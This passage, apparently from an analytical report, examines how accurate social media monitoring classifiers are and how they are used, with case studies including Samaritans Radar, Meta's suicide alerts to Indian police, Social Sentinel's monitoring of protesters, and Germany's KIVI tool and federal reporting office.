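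The most realistic test of a welfare classifier used private text that teenagers typed on their phones (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026, *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*). Trained raters read 171,468 entries and found 749 about suicide, a base rate of 0.44%. A word list built for teenage slang identified 86% of these and wrongly flagged about 0.3% of the rest, yet 43% of its flags were wrong. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, identified the same share, but 64% of its flags were wrong. In a younger group with a base rate of 0.06%, the word list's F1 score fell from 68 to 40.

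Even when a post is correctly flagged as being about suicide, its writer may not want to die. Staff read all 8,247 entries that the list had flagged in one group, and 53% were about suicide. About a fifth of those were jokes or exaggeration, and only about 14.5% expressed the writer's own, current and apparently sincere wish or plan to die. That is roughly one in thirteen of all the flagged entries. A school or police force that treated every flag as an emergency would mostly be responding to teenagers who were joking, worrying about a friend or talking about the past.

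Classifiers often score higher in tests on public posts because the task is easier. Kallstenius, Duvernoy and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, sorted 60,889 Reddit and Twitter posts into nine categories such as anxiety and suicidal ideation. GPT-4o mini missed 32.5% of the posts in the suicidal category, a classifier based on word frequencies missed 2.0%, and a combination of that classifier with a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini missed 1.9%. The labels came from the forum where a post appeared or from what its author claimed, and no clinician assessed the people who wrote the posts. Kallstenius and colleagues acknowledge that a model can do well on such labels by learning how people write in each forum.

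Finding people at risk seems harder than finding posts that sound suicidal. The systematic review *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* lists one model for detecting suicidal tweets that was correct for 92% of the tweets it flagged. Another model used images posted by 841 people, 10.9% of whom were at high risk. It found about half of those at high risk, and 30% of the people it flagged were in that group.

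There is more evidence on how rare extremist content is than on how accurately classifiers detect it. *Beyond the pale* (2026) searched a sample of the text that companies use to train language models and found about one extremist document in 2,000, probably an underestimate because the first filter missed some. If extremist posts were equally common, about 31% of the posts flagged by the classifier in the worked example would actually be extremist.

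Complaints are the easiest case. *What does the public want their local government to hear?* (2025) describes software trained on hand-labelled public comments from seven Michigan cities to recognise comments that call on the government to act. People who address their council usually want something, so the base rate of such comments is probably high. A wrong flag also does little harm, since it only means that a clerk reads a comment that asked for nothing.

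### Quotations, jokes and reclaimed words

A post can contain the words of a threat or an insult without being one. One tweet that scored highly for hate in the *HateDay* test only asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians subhuman. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that language models often confused quoting harmful words with using them, and so flagged posts that argued against hatred. Prompts that explained the difference reduced these errors.

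Newer systems still make this mistake. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five freely available systems on harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as ones that quote a slur to condemn it. The two larger language models wrongly flagged 26% and 61% of the English sentences. A smaller one flagged about two-thirds of the sentences that rebutted hate. The test writers chose sentences for their difficulty, and the developers built these language models to check requests to chatbots, so the rates for ordinary posts should be lower.

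Some groups have reclaimed slurs and use them among friends with affection or pride. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight systems on 300 posts containing such words. At least five members of the relevant community had already labelled each post. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use. The systems' overall scores on kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Scores were worst for the slur that Black people have reclaimed. Telling another system, ShieldGemma, that reclaimed uses were acceptable made it more lenient towards hostile uses too. The eight systems are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the best current models may do better.

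Political exaggeration causes both false alarms and missed threats. Coders for Chen and colleagues sometimes disagreed about whether "destroying" an opponent in a debate counted as violent, and the software missed threats phrased as references to guillotines. Keyword tools can also mistake talk about a video game for a threat, according to Just Security's *Advances in AI Increase Risks of Government Social Media Monitoring*.

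Song lyrics pose a similar problem, although the best evidence concerns the music rather than the software. In *Violent music vs violence and music*, Kleinberg and McFarlane (2020) compared the lyrics of drill, a style of rap with violent themes, with three kinds of violent crime that London police had recorded, and found no meaningful relationship. A classifier may well flag a fan's post that quotes a violent verse, but the flag is weak evidence of what the fan will do.

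### Dialects and languages

In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The annotators were part of the cause. They called fewer tweets offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in, as Sabadin and colleagues recount.

The gap was still there in 2025, when *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues) tested software that detects emotions, which monitoring tools also use. The 875 tweets came from Los Angeles, and only African American speakers of African American English labelled the tweets that used the dialect heavily. SpanEmo, a popular model, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the general English tweets and 60% of the African American English ones. The rate also more than doubled for models based on GPT. These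 annotators generally saw more emotion in tweets than outsiders did, so the choice of annotators probably doesn't explain the gap.

Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, also found that a widely used toxicity model gave text in African American English scores 1.8 times as high on average. *SLAyiNG* (2025) found that two classifiers labelled 7.8% and 31.2% of harmless examples of queer slang as toxic. All these tests predate the strongest models of late 2026, so they can't show whether the gap has since closed.

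The differences between languages are larger. Sabadin and colleagues measured how reliably each system ranked hateful sentences without slurs above similar but harmless ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The last column gives a comparable score for native speakers.

| Language | Small Qwen3Guard | Large Qwen3Guard | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
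| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| German | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Larger models improved the ranking in nine of the eleven languages but barely did so in Arabic or romanised Hindi, although PolyGuard's training covered both. The large Qwen3Guard flagged fewer harmless sentences in romanised Hindi than in any other language, because it flagged few sentences of any kind and missed 77% of the hateful ones. An agency that checked only for wrongful flags would therefore get the wrong impression of how well the model handles romanised Hindi.

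Translation can add errors before a classifier processes a post. Just Security describes Instagram users whose profiles contained the word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and an Arabic phrase praising God, and whose English translations contained the word "terrorist". Accuracy can also decline over time. Sabadin and colleagues recommend replacing test sentences regularly because the vocabulary of abuse changes quickly.

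### Why annotators disagree

All these scores compare software with human labels, and people often disagree about the labels. The coders for Chen and colleagues trained together until they agreed on how to apply a written definition, but they still split on 676 of the 30,000 posts. That is 2.3% of the total, but nearly three times the number that the majority called violent. Kappa was 0.48, because coders agree easily about the thousands of posts on other subjects and much less about the few that might be threats.

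The coders disagreed over whether implied threats counted, how likely harm had to be, and how to treat satire and hypothetical remarks about what people should do if something happened. Dan's "Somebody should burn the place down" raises most of these problems. It names no culprit or time, and it may be exaggeration.

Defining a violent post involves choices. These coders counted "I am going to kill you" as violent even if the author lived too far away to do it, because the words alone could cause psychological harm. A police force that wants to prevent attacks might exclude that post, while one that wants to protect people from intimidation would include it.

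Annotators from the affected group can still disagree with one another about how to label a post. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected the labels that Chance and Chang later used. Agreement was 0.06 among Black annotators, 0.15 among LGBTQ+ annotators and 0.21 among women, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. There were only 21 annotators, recruited through networks for AI researchers, so the results can't be generalised to these groups. Still, software can hardly match a community's judgement closely if its members barely agree. Some of the poor scores for reclaimed slurs therefore reflect doubtful labels, though that doesn't excuse a system that flags every reclaimed use.

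Mahajan and Rangaswamy (2025) note in *Extreme Speech Classification in the Era of LLMs* that annotators also often disagree about which kind of extreme speech a post contains. If an agency reports 95% accuracy, its software matched the labels people gave to 95% of the posts in its test set. To judge that figure, an outsider needs to know who those people were and what instructions they were given.

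### What better accuracy cannot settle

If the software is looking for criticism of the government, correct flags do more harm than wrong ones, and a perfect classifier is more dangerous than a poor one. A perfect classifier lets a censor find every critic who posts, whereas a poor one misses many critics and wastes the censor's time on people who weren't criticizing the government. Those people may suffer for it, and Schauer would expect the mistakes to frighten others. In the model of dissent by Daymude and colleagues, better detection has the same effect as more surveillance, and moderate critics are the ones who start to hold back.

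Base rates also help the censor, because criticism is far more common than threats. Suppose that 1% of the 10 million daily posts criticise the government. The classifier in the worked example gave officers an unmanageable number of false alarms about arson, but with the same error rates it would flag 90,000 critical posts and 9,900 others, a precision of about 90%.

Researchers already do this kind of sorting for scholarly reasons. In *The Enemy from Within*, Rivlin-Angert and Mor-Lan (2025) trained a model to find attacks on the legitimacy of political actors in Hebrew speeches, news and Facebook posts, with an F1 score of 74. *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (2025) used a language model to judge whether events in Chinese social media posts were good or bad from the Chinese government's perspective, and also classified commenters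 by their stance towards official policy. The researchers wanted to study how people criticise the state, but a ministry could use the same labels to draw up a list of critics.

Trying to make a classifier more accurate can make it more intrusive. The system in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) tries to tell reclaimed slurs from hostile ones by first estimating from a user's tweet and profile whether that person is LGBTQ+. It did about as well as an ordinary classifier that made no such guess. An agency that used such a system, even a more accurate one, would have to guess which users were gay, and in a country that punishes homosexuality those guesses could do far more harm than misreading their posts.

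## Welfare, emergency and complaint systems in practice

Many people who complain online want an official to read the post. Indian Railways has a team working day and night to answer passengers' tweets to the Ministry of Railways. *NLP based grievance redressal system for Indian Railways* (2021) proposes software to sort those tweets, but notes that the software could not match the team's expertise.

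Software can save railway staff some reading, but much of the work comes after a complaint has been found. One passenger tweeted about a water leak on a platform at Bhandup station. The word "leakage" marks the tweet as a complaint, and the railway knows from the station's name where to send someone. Another passenger wanted a refund for a booking that had produced no ticket. Staff can't act on that until they know the passenger's phone number, user ID, booking date and transaction number, so someone has to write back and ask for them.

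Deciding where to send a complaint is harder than recognising one. In the Michigan study, *What does the public want their local government to hear?*, 88% of the hand-labelled comments called for action, so a program that flagged everything would have been right 88% of the time. A simple statistical classifier reached a precision of 95% and missed none. Its average F1 score fell from 97 to 32 when it had to recognise the ten leading civic subjects instead. RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, scored 76 on that task, and about one in five of its labels were wrong. Current models would probably do better, and a mistake only means that a complaint goes to the wrong department first.

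Sorting complaints to the police is more delicate because political posts are mixed in with them. *Online Social Media and Police in India* (2014) describes people using police forces' own pages to report traffic problems, blackmailers and trouble with shops, and to ask what had happened to earlier complaints. One told the Delhi traffic police, "NO ACTION SO FAR DAY 6." Others publicised a political party or complained about politicians in general. Software instructed to forward complaints might well pass the political ones to the police too.

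The people who posted on those pages had chosen to address the police. Anand, Gautam and colleagues (2020), in *An Iterative Approach for Identifying Complaint Based Tweets in Social Media Platforms*, present a method for finding transport complaints on Twitter. A railway could use a similar method to find passengers who complained to their friends but never contacted it. It would learn of more problems, such as leaks, but those passengers wouldn't know it was reading their posts.

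Accuracy scores don't measure whether the software gets pipes mended sooner. To find out, a railway would have to compare repair times at similar stations with and without it.

### Rescue requests and epidemics

During a flood, software might have to pick out a post such as "Two of us on the roof at 14 Mill Lane, water rising" from thousands of prayers, warnings and news reports, and pass the address to a rescue service. Privacy objections are weak at that point because the person posting wants the authorities to find her. They get stronger after the flood, because the resulting list also shows which homes stood empty and who was sheltering with whom.

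A false alarm in a flood can send a rescue boat to the wrong street. Human review would prevent some of these mistakes but would also delay the boats, so it might be better to review only the doubtful posts. A service that relied on posts alone would miss people with a dead battery or no account. The benefit of monitoring posts depends on how many people can post but can't get through by phone, which tests on old disaster tweets don't measure.

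Health bodies often don't need people's addresses, since they mostly want to know what worries a population. *Using Machine Learning Technology (Early Artificial Intelligence–Supported Response With Social Listening Platform)* (White, Gombert and colleagues, 2023) describes EARS, a platform that the World Health Organization (WHO) built during the covid pandemic. EARS collected 215 million posts between December 2020 and February 2022, and the pilot covered 30 countries and nine languages.

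Experts drew up 41 categories of conversation about covid and gave each a list of keywords. The software linked posts that used similar words and spread the labels along those links. A post containing the keyword "symptom" would go into a category about illness, and a post without the keyword would probably go there too if it shared many other words with the first. The software discarded posts that resembled no category. In English and Spanish, this method had better precision and recall than searches using the same keywords.

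The public version of EARS shows only anonymous totals, such as which subjects are growing in which country. No one acts on a single post, so no reviewer needs to approve each one. WHO staff and selected partners also tested a private version with more detailed but still anonymous data. White and colleagues point out that marketing tools often try to identify individuals, which public health bodies should avoid.

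*Four Key Questions to Guide Human Rights–based Social Listening during Infodemics* identifies speed as the main advantage of this kind of listening over older methods such as surveys. But a test of how well software sorts posts can't show whether a health ministry that used the results changed its advice, or whether the new advice persuaded more people. Most of the data came from Twitter, and White and colleagues warn that such samples often underrepresent women, so a ministry might also respond quickly to concerns that don't reflect those of the wider public.

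The WHO published ethical guidance on social listening in health emergencies in April 2025. The announcement, in HIFA's *WHO EPI-WIN* (2025), lists risks including privacy breaches, misuse of data, harm to vulnerable people and loss of trust in health institutions. A commentary by some of the people behind the guidance argues that social listening needs safeguards to succeed, because people who see it as surveillance may stop complying with health advice (summarised in University of Zurich's *New publication in BMJ Public Health*). This prediction is plausible, but there are other reasons for safeguards even if it is wrong.

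*Ethical Considerations in Infodemic Management*, a literature review, recommends informed consent whenever possible but also reports the view that people may sometimes have a duty to contribute data without it. Asking the people who wrote 215 million posts for consent would probably have been impractical, so how the data are used later may matter more. WHO's *Ethics in public health surveillance* sets a firm rule that no one should share data collected for public health in order to act against individuals. However, it then says that police and benefit agencies may "usually" get access only after due legal process, so they can still obtain the data in some cases.

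The purposes of social listening are also loosely defined. *Social Listening and its Issues* observes that WHO documents mention climate behaviour, gender equality and mental health alongside epidemics, without making clear which health purposes they exclude. Ho and Caals (2025), in *The WHO Pandemic Agreement’s Missing Epistemic Architectures*, note that the guidance tells listeners to give marginalised people a fair hearing, but find it unclear how national laws would put this into practice. A health ministry that wanted to track religious objections to vaccines could probably describe this, perhaps correctly, as public health.

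### Samaritans Radar

On 29 October 2014, the British suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, an app that emailed subscribers whenever someone they followed on Twitter posted a tweet containing certain words or phrases. The email linked to the tweet and to advice on offering support. No one at the charity read the tweets, so the only human check was the recipient's judgement.

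Samaritans suspended the app on 7 November, nine days after the launch, and apologised a week later. It closed the app for good in March 2015. It also deleted all the data.

The charity had defended the app by saying that subscribers could see the tweets anyway and that Radar gave them a "second chance" to notice a call for help (quoted in Responsible Data's *Reflection Stories 2, Communication*). Many of the people whose tweets Radar scanned objected. Nobody had told them or asked for their consent, and they could not tell which of their followers had signed up. Some said they would have to censor their tweets and so lose a place where they had found support. Others pointed out that a bully could subscribe as easily as a friend and learn when a victim was at their weakest. BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* reports that some critics said the app made people with mental health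 problems feel more vulnerable.

These were fears, and nine days were too few to show whether people really tweeted less. They are still relevant because no authority was involved and no one faced a legal penalty. Schauer's theory of fear of legal punishment therefore explains little here, and the case fits well with Penney's objection that people also hold back when no punishment is possible.

There was little evidence that Radar could help. Samaritans cited a 2013 study that found an association between the rate of at-risk tweets and suicide rates. Such an association might help a health service decide where to put clinics, but it doesn't show that the person who wrote a given tweet is in danger, or that emailing one of their followers would make them safer.

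### Facebook's alerts to emergency services

Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) announced that the company was using pattern recognition to find posts and live videos in which someone might be expressing thoughts of suicide. Facebook runs several classifiers together to maximise recall, which also produces more false alarms. It refers the most serious cases to people who can visit in person.

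Trained reviewers at Facebook read each flagged post to weed out false alarms, whether software or a worried friend reported it. If the person who posted it seems to be at risk, Facebook shows them helpline numbers and suggests contacting a friend. According to Facebook (2018), it may also call the local authorities if the danger looks imminent.

Facebook counted over 100 "wellness checks" by emergency responders in the month before the 2017 announcement and over 1,000 by September 2018. In November 2018, its head of safety said there had been 3,500 reports in a year, about ten a day, according to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018). That total excluded cases flagged by other users, as well as Europe, where Facebook had not deployed the system. According to Advisory Board (2019), a US health research firm, the company blamed European Union data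 protection law, which restricts the collection of health details.

All these figures count Facebook's actions. They don't include how many of the people were in danger, how many had an unnecessary visit from officers, or what happened to them afterwards. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* notes that there is little information even about what a wellness check involves. Meta's more recent statement, *Suicide prevention*, says that such checks have saved lives.

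The police in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh have received these alerts since 2022 and have published more. *Meta Flagged A Suicide Post. Police Had Minutes To Save The Man* (Srivastava, 2026) describes two cases. Late one evening in November 2025, a 22-year-old man posted a video that suggested he was trying to kill himself. Officers traced him within five minutes of getting the call and found him alive in bed. His parents had noticed nothing. In the other case, an officer reached a village 16 minutes after the alert and found a 19-year-old who was about to end his life. These accounts suggest that the alerts do some good.

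How much good they do is another matter. The police have published running totals of the people they count as saved. Subtracting each total from the next gives the following:

| Period | People counted as saved | Per month, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to mid-June 2024 | 457 | 26 |
| Mid-June 2024 to November 2025 | 1,140 | 65 |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | 1,414 | 236 |

The totals come from Greater Kashmir, Srivastava and The Tribune. The monthly rate has risen about ninefold, which could mean that Meta sends more alerts, that the police respond to more of them, or that the police now use a looser definition of a life saved.

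There are signs that the police counted rescues generously from the start. In the first period, Meta sent nearly 740 alerts, and the police counted 457 people as saved. The official statement attributes the difference to problems in reaching people, such as vague locations and switched-off phones. It mentions no false alarms, so the police may have counted everyone they reached as saved. Yet false alarms happen. Officers once went door to door with a photograph of a student who, when they found her, said she had posted her video only to get views. The head of the police social media centre also told Srivastava that officers had arrived in time in every case so far, which is hard to reconcile with the alerts where they never found the person.

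The police count of lives saved can be roughly checked against the state's death statistics when they appear. At the latest rate, the police would count about 2,800 lives saved in a year, and the state recorded over 18,000 suicides in 2022. If all 2,800 people would otherwise have died, the alerts should by now be cutting suicides in the state by about 15%, which should show in the statistics. A much smaller fall would not make the system useless. Most people who talk about suicide, and many who attempt it, survive without a police visit, so the number of deaths prevented is surely lower than the number of people reached.

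The police visits also have drawbacks. Officers told Srivastava that they had no training in counselling and learned from experience. One gently warned a man of the legal consequences just after he had tried to kill himself. The officer looking for the 19-year-old showed his video to villagers, so his neighbours learned of his despair before his family did. Officers said they kept a quiet watch on another household after visiting it. Samir Parikh, a psychiatrist who has worked with Meta, describes such visits as psychological first aid, which needs to be followed by proper care. The police were still in talks with UNICEF about arranging telephone counsellors.

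The police trace people through their phone's SIM registration and live location data, with help from the server of the state's Special Task Force. They could use the same system to find the author of a post that insulted a minister. Meta partly controls how this channel is used because it decides which posts to send, but it does not publish its error rates for Indian languages or its threshold for calling the police.

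### Social Sentinel

Social Sentinel, a social media monitoring service for campuses, grew out of a police briefing at the University of Vermont in the mid-2000s. A sergeant told the chief, Gary Margolis, about some thefts, a sexual assault and a planned protest at the university's executive offices. Margolis asked how he knew, and learned that a dispatcher had been reading Facebook. He decided that campuses needed a "digital beat cop", and in 2014 he and a partner created the service from a small company that published campus crime figures.

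They sold it as a way to prevent shootings and suicides. The software scanned public posts for signs that someone might harm themselves or others, and sent alerts to the school or its police. The University of North Texas signed up in 2015 for $15,000 a year. Pulitzer Center's *Tracked* (2022), an investigation by Ari Sen and Derêka Bennett for *The Dallas Morning News*, identified at least 37 colleges that had used the service. Margolis put the number in the hundreds. At least 52 Texas school districts also bought it, including Uvalde's, where a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers in 2022.

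By August 2015, the company had added a feature that let customers upload a list of Twitter accounts to follow. When it told the police chief of North Carolina State University, he replied that the feature would help with threat assessment. A related feature, the Local+ list, let customers add their own words and phrases, which could change the purpose of the system. A threat classifier selects posts because they seem dangerous, but once customers could enter the name of a group or an event, the software also selected posts because of who wrote them or what they were about. These alerts went to the same officers through the same channel.

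Kennesaw State University in Georgia used this freedom to monitor protesters in 2017. Before a US senator's town hall meeting, an analyst in the university's police department entered information about demonstrators and protest groups and set up searches for posts about the event. A police briefing on the meeting named Marisa Pyle, a 19-year-old activist from another college, who did not know the police were interested in her. The department also monitored protests against President Trump's travel ban and against the university's former chancellor. An analyst's job description listed "civil unrest" and "protests" among the things to look for.

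The next year, police at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill used the list feature during protests against a Confederate statue. Social Sentinel's staff entered some of the keywords. The university denies that it monitored the protests and says the company was trying to sell it an extra product. The reporters found no evidence that the list cost extra. In 2019, a Social Sentinel employee sent North Carolina A&T a list of suggested terms about a cheerleader who said her coaches had mishandled her rape complaint. The university's social media manager replied, "Yes, please add these in."

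The company says the service cannot monitor protests. Its chief executive told the reporters that "the word protest is not even in our engines." That may be true of the classifier, but a customer could supply the word. The company's marketing also contradicts him. A marketer offered colleges help with "forestalling" protests, and a company white paper explained how alerts during a demonstration could help police identify "leaders or agitators".

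Social Sentinel knew about the danger and, in November 2015, sent North Texas a draft rule against monitoring protests unless they threatened public safety, though there is no sign that the university adopted it. After the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) revealed that police had used a rival product, Geofeedia, to monitor Black Lives Matter protesters, Social Sentinel stopped selling to local police departments, according to a former employee. It continued to sell to campus police. None of the colleges that answered the reporters had specific rules for using the service.

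By 2019, the company was offering to monitor private communications as well as public posts. It offered to scan students' university email and told two colleges that it could monitor Google Docs and Facebook messages. The reporters could not find a college that had bought email monitoring, but the chief executive said some had.

No one has shown that the service did what its makers promised. In his account of the investigation, Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023), Sen writes that he and Bennett found no evidence that an alert had saved a student's life. Of the nearly 4,200 flagged posts they obtained, thousands were harmless. A dozen school officials doubted the system, and some thought close to 99% of its alerts were false. That figure is a guess by frustrated customers, but it happens to match the precision of about 1% in the worked example of threats. The police chief of North Central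 Texas College could recall only one alert about a troubling situation, and it involved a student who was already known to her officers and in no immediate danger. The reporters also found a former college football player who spent months in jail after campus police received an alert about his posts.

There is not enough evidence to conclude that colleges which buy such a tool usually use it to monitor protesters. The reporters suspected this from the start and looked for it, but they found clear records of it at only a few campuses. The records are also poor, since only two of the 37 colleges released their Local+ lists. The change required little at Kennesaw State, where nobody rebuilt the software or signed a new contract, and an analyst did the work on her supervisors' instructions. It may not have been function creep at all. The sergeant's briefing included a protest, so the founders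 may have had protests in mind from the beginning and left them out of the public description.

After the first story appeared, a North Carolina legislator opened an inquiry, and Chapel Hill ended its contract. The owner, Navigate360, called the reporting inaccurate and out of date. It had already renamed the product Navigate360 Detect.

### Other recipients and less detail

If the alerts had gone to campus counsellors instead of campus police, the counsellors would have had less use for a list of agitators, and the football player might have been phoned instead of held in a cell. Samaritans Radar suggests that changing who receives the alerts is only a partial solution. People whose tweets it scanned objected that followers could monitor them without their knowledge or consent. Followers were also in some ways worse recipients than officials, because they were untrained, unvetted and accountable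 to no one. A crisis line with trained staff, working openly and only for people who had signed up, would meet most of those objections, but it would miss everyone who hadn't signed up, who may be the people most in need.

Helpers also can't trace a phone. The 22-year-old man's parents were in the same house and didn't know that anything was wrong, and a counsellor in another city could have done nothing for him without the police. A counsellor could still read each alert first and call the police only when someone had to be found. Facebook's reviewers already do something similar, but they work for the company. Another stage of review would delay the response by minutes. Meta and the police could work out how often that delay would matter from records of when each alert arrived and the person's condition when officers arrived.

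Reporting only totals gives better protection against the abuse of names, provided that someone deletes the names or never collects them. With only a weekly count of threats, Kennesaw State could not have followed Pyle, but it could not have stopped a gunman either. Reporting only totals therefore loses nearly all of the benefit in emergencies, but very little in public health. Complaints fall in between. Forty complaints about the same platform are enough to get a pipe mended without names, but a refund has to go to a particular passenger, who can send the details privately. Totals protect groups less, because a government could use a count of angry posts by district to decide where to send riot police.

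Social Sentinel could have avoided much of the trouble more easily by leaving out customers' keyword lists. The classifier would still have scanned for threats and suicide risk, and colleges would have lost little of what the advertising promised except the ability to follow people they already considered dangerous. This remedy is harder to apply to a language model that takes written instructions, because anyone who can edit the instructions can do what the lists did. The vendor would have to prevent customers from editing them, and even that might not be enough, since Social Sentinel's own staff were entering the keywords.

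## Germany's media regulators and the federal police reporting office

When software used by Germany's media regulators flags a post, an employee and then a lawyer review it before it can reach the police. That is more review than at Kennesaw State, where an analyst could start watching protesters by typing in some names. Members of parliament have also obtained enough figures to make the German system the best-documented of its kind.

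The regulators are 14 public bodies, separate from the police, that supervise broadcasting and online media. They named their tool KIVI, from *KI*, the German abbreviation for AI, and *vigilare*, Latin for "to be vigilant". A Berlin company, Condat, began building it in 2020 and had a prototype within half a year. According to the Media Authority of North Rhine-Westphalia, it works like this:

1. KIVI scans more than 10,000 public profiles and websites a day, on platforms that include X, YouTube, Telegram and the Russian network VK.
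2. It picks out possible violations and sorts them into categories such as hate speech, violence and pornography. Employees see the category before they open an item and can have disturbing pictures blurred.
3. An employee checks each suspicion. If it holds up, the employee notes this in KIVI and sends the case to the legal team.
4. If it doesn't, the case goes back into the tool, which is supposed to learn from the mistake.
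5. Only after the legal team has the case does the regulator act against whoever posted the content.

The feedback in step 4 covers only posts that KIVI flagged. Staff never see most of the illegal posts it misses, so they can't correct those errors. The tool could raise fewer false alarms each year while also missing more illegal posts, and staff might notice only the drop in false alarms.

Few cases reach the police. In 2025 BLM, the Bavarian regulator, referred 51 suspected criminal hate posts to prosecutors in Munich and another 60, which had no link to Bavaria or no traceable author, to the federal police, for a total of about two a week. Most of BLM's cases involving suspected crimes came from monitoring with KIVI, and the rest came from complaints and tips.

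KIVI seems to have increased the number of cases. Etteldorf (2025), in *Youth protection organisations report high numbers of checks and complaints*, describes a report by the regulators' commission for the protection of minors, whose online cases rose from 99 in one two-year period to 553 in the next. Most cases involved incitement to hatred, banned symbols or Holocaust denial. The commission mainly credits better cooperation and technical tools, including KIVI. But enquiries and complaints to the commission also more than tripled, so some of the increase would probably have happened without the software.

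### What the regulators disclose

In January 2026, Robert Eschricht, a member of Berlin's parliament for the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), asked the city government 23 questions about KIVI. The government passed them to the media regulator for Berlin and Brandenburg, whose answers appear in Senat von Berlin's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Telemedienaufsicht* (2026).

| Subject of the question | Answer |
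|---|---|
| Running costs | About €900 a month |
| Who decides whether a post breaks the law | Employees, who apply media law and make no final judgement about crimes |
| Which authorities have access | Only the media regulators |
| Keywords | KIVI uses lists that the regulators maintain and keep secret |
| Accounts and websites covered | No breakdown |
| Sites that produce the most flags | No breakdown |
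| Confirmed violations, by year and type | No breakdown |
| Referrals to police and prosecutors | No breakdown |
| Data protection impact assessment | A self-audit, which the regulator considers equivalent |

The regulator keeps the keywords secret so that the people it supervises can't adapt their content to avoid them. This is sensible, since a slight respelling can defeat a word list, but it only justifies hiding the lists from the public. A court or an outside auditor could read them in confidence and check that they contain slurs and Nazi slogans rather than the names of political parties.

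Secrecy can't explain why the totals are missing. The regulator says only that it doesn't compile them, but employees already record in KIVI which suspicions they confirm. The Bavarian regulator also uses KIVI to log posts that the federal police want removed, 1,132 of them in 2025, and says this makes it easy to produce statistics. An annual figure for KIVI's precision, the share of its flags that employees confirm, should therefore take little work. Without it, outsiders can't tell how often KIVI's flags are right.

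The regulators bought KIVI to search for violations, but in Bavaria it now also holds a log of posts that the police have already found. This second use is small and may be only record-keeping, since the regulators are responsible for getting such posts removed anyway.

The regulators say KIVI finds violations faster than staff could by hand and spares employees some of the worst images. Tobias Schmid, who directs the North Rhine-Westphalia authority, also argues, much as Norton does, that freedom of expression needs protection from hate and incitement. The software costs €900 a month, so the main limits on what the regulators could look for are the law they apply and the time their staff have.

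### The federal reporting office

Posts that look criminal can go to the *Zentrale Meldestelle für strafbare Inhalte im Internet* (ZMI), a reporting office that opened at the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) in February 2022. It doesn't search for posts itself, and in August 2025 it used no AI, according to the German government's answer to another set of AfD questions, *Transparenz, Kontrolle und Neutralität der externen Meldestrukturen im Umfeld der Zentralen Meldestelle* (2025). The office has about 70 full-time equivalent staff. They read what partner organisations send, judge whether it may be a crime or a sign of danger, try to identify the author and pass the case to the police in the right state.

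The ZMI received 36,015 reports from January 2024 to June 2025. Adding up the government's quarterly figures gives these totals:

| Sender | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HessenGegenHetze, a hotline run by the state of Hesse | 16,864 | 47% |
| REspect!, a hotline run by a youth foundation | 13,875 | 39% |
| Media regulators | 3,665 | 10% |
| Prosecutors in Hesse and Munich | 396 | 1% |
| Others, including the BKA itself and platforms | 1,215 | 3% |

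The hotlines rely on the public to send them posts. REspect!'s *Kennzahlen 2025* (2026) counts 21,813 such reports in 2025. Staff pass the posts they consider criminal to the BKA. If the police confirm the suspicion and the post is still online, staff ask the platform to delete it. Since October 2024, REspect! has been a "trusted flagger", a status under the European Union's Digital Services Act that obliges platforms to deal with its requests first, though they still decide whether to delete the post. heise online's *Almost all reports to the BKA are made by "trusted flaggers"* (2025) also applies the term to the Hesse hotline and the media regulators, but the ZMI treats all its partners' reports alike, regardless of the label.

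The ZMI classed about 87% of reports as criminally relevant (30,873) and rejected the other 4,745. This rate is almost no help in judging KIVI's accuracy, because only a tenth of the reports came from the media regulators, whose staff had already removed the false alarms. The rate also reflects only the ZMI's initial assessment. The share it rejected rose from 6% in early 2024 to 16% in the second quarter of 2025, which could mean that the hotlines became less careful or the ZMI became stricter.

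Prosecutors in Hesse have sent back 73 reports since 2021 because they assessed them differently, but none since the start of 2024. The two offices may now agree on every report, or the prosecutors may have stopped checking. Human review has apparently failed elsewhere in the BKA. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) describes how the BKA reported two legal YouTube videos as child abuse material.

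For 20,425 cases, the ZMI found a German police force responsible. By offence, they divide as follows:

| Suspected offence | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols of banned organisations | 8,302 | 41% |
| Insulting or defaming politicians | 6,227 | 30% |
| Incitement to hatred | 3,412 | 17% |
| Approving of crimes | 2,074 | 10% |
| Public calls to commit a crime | 130 | 0.6% |
| Everything else | 280 | 1.4% |

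Threats are the usual justification for monitoring, but only 26 cases in the last row fall under the law against threatening a person. If authorities treated Dan's remark about burning down the police station as a crime, they would probably classify it with the 130 public calls.

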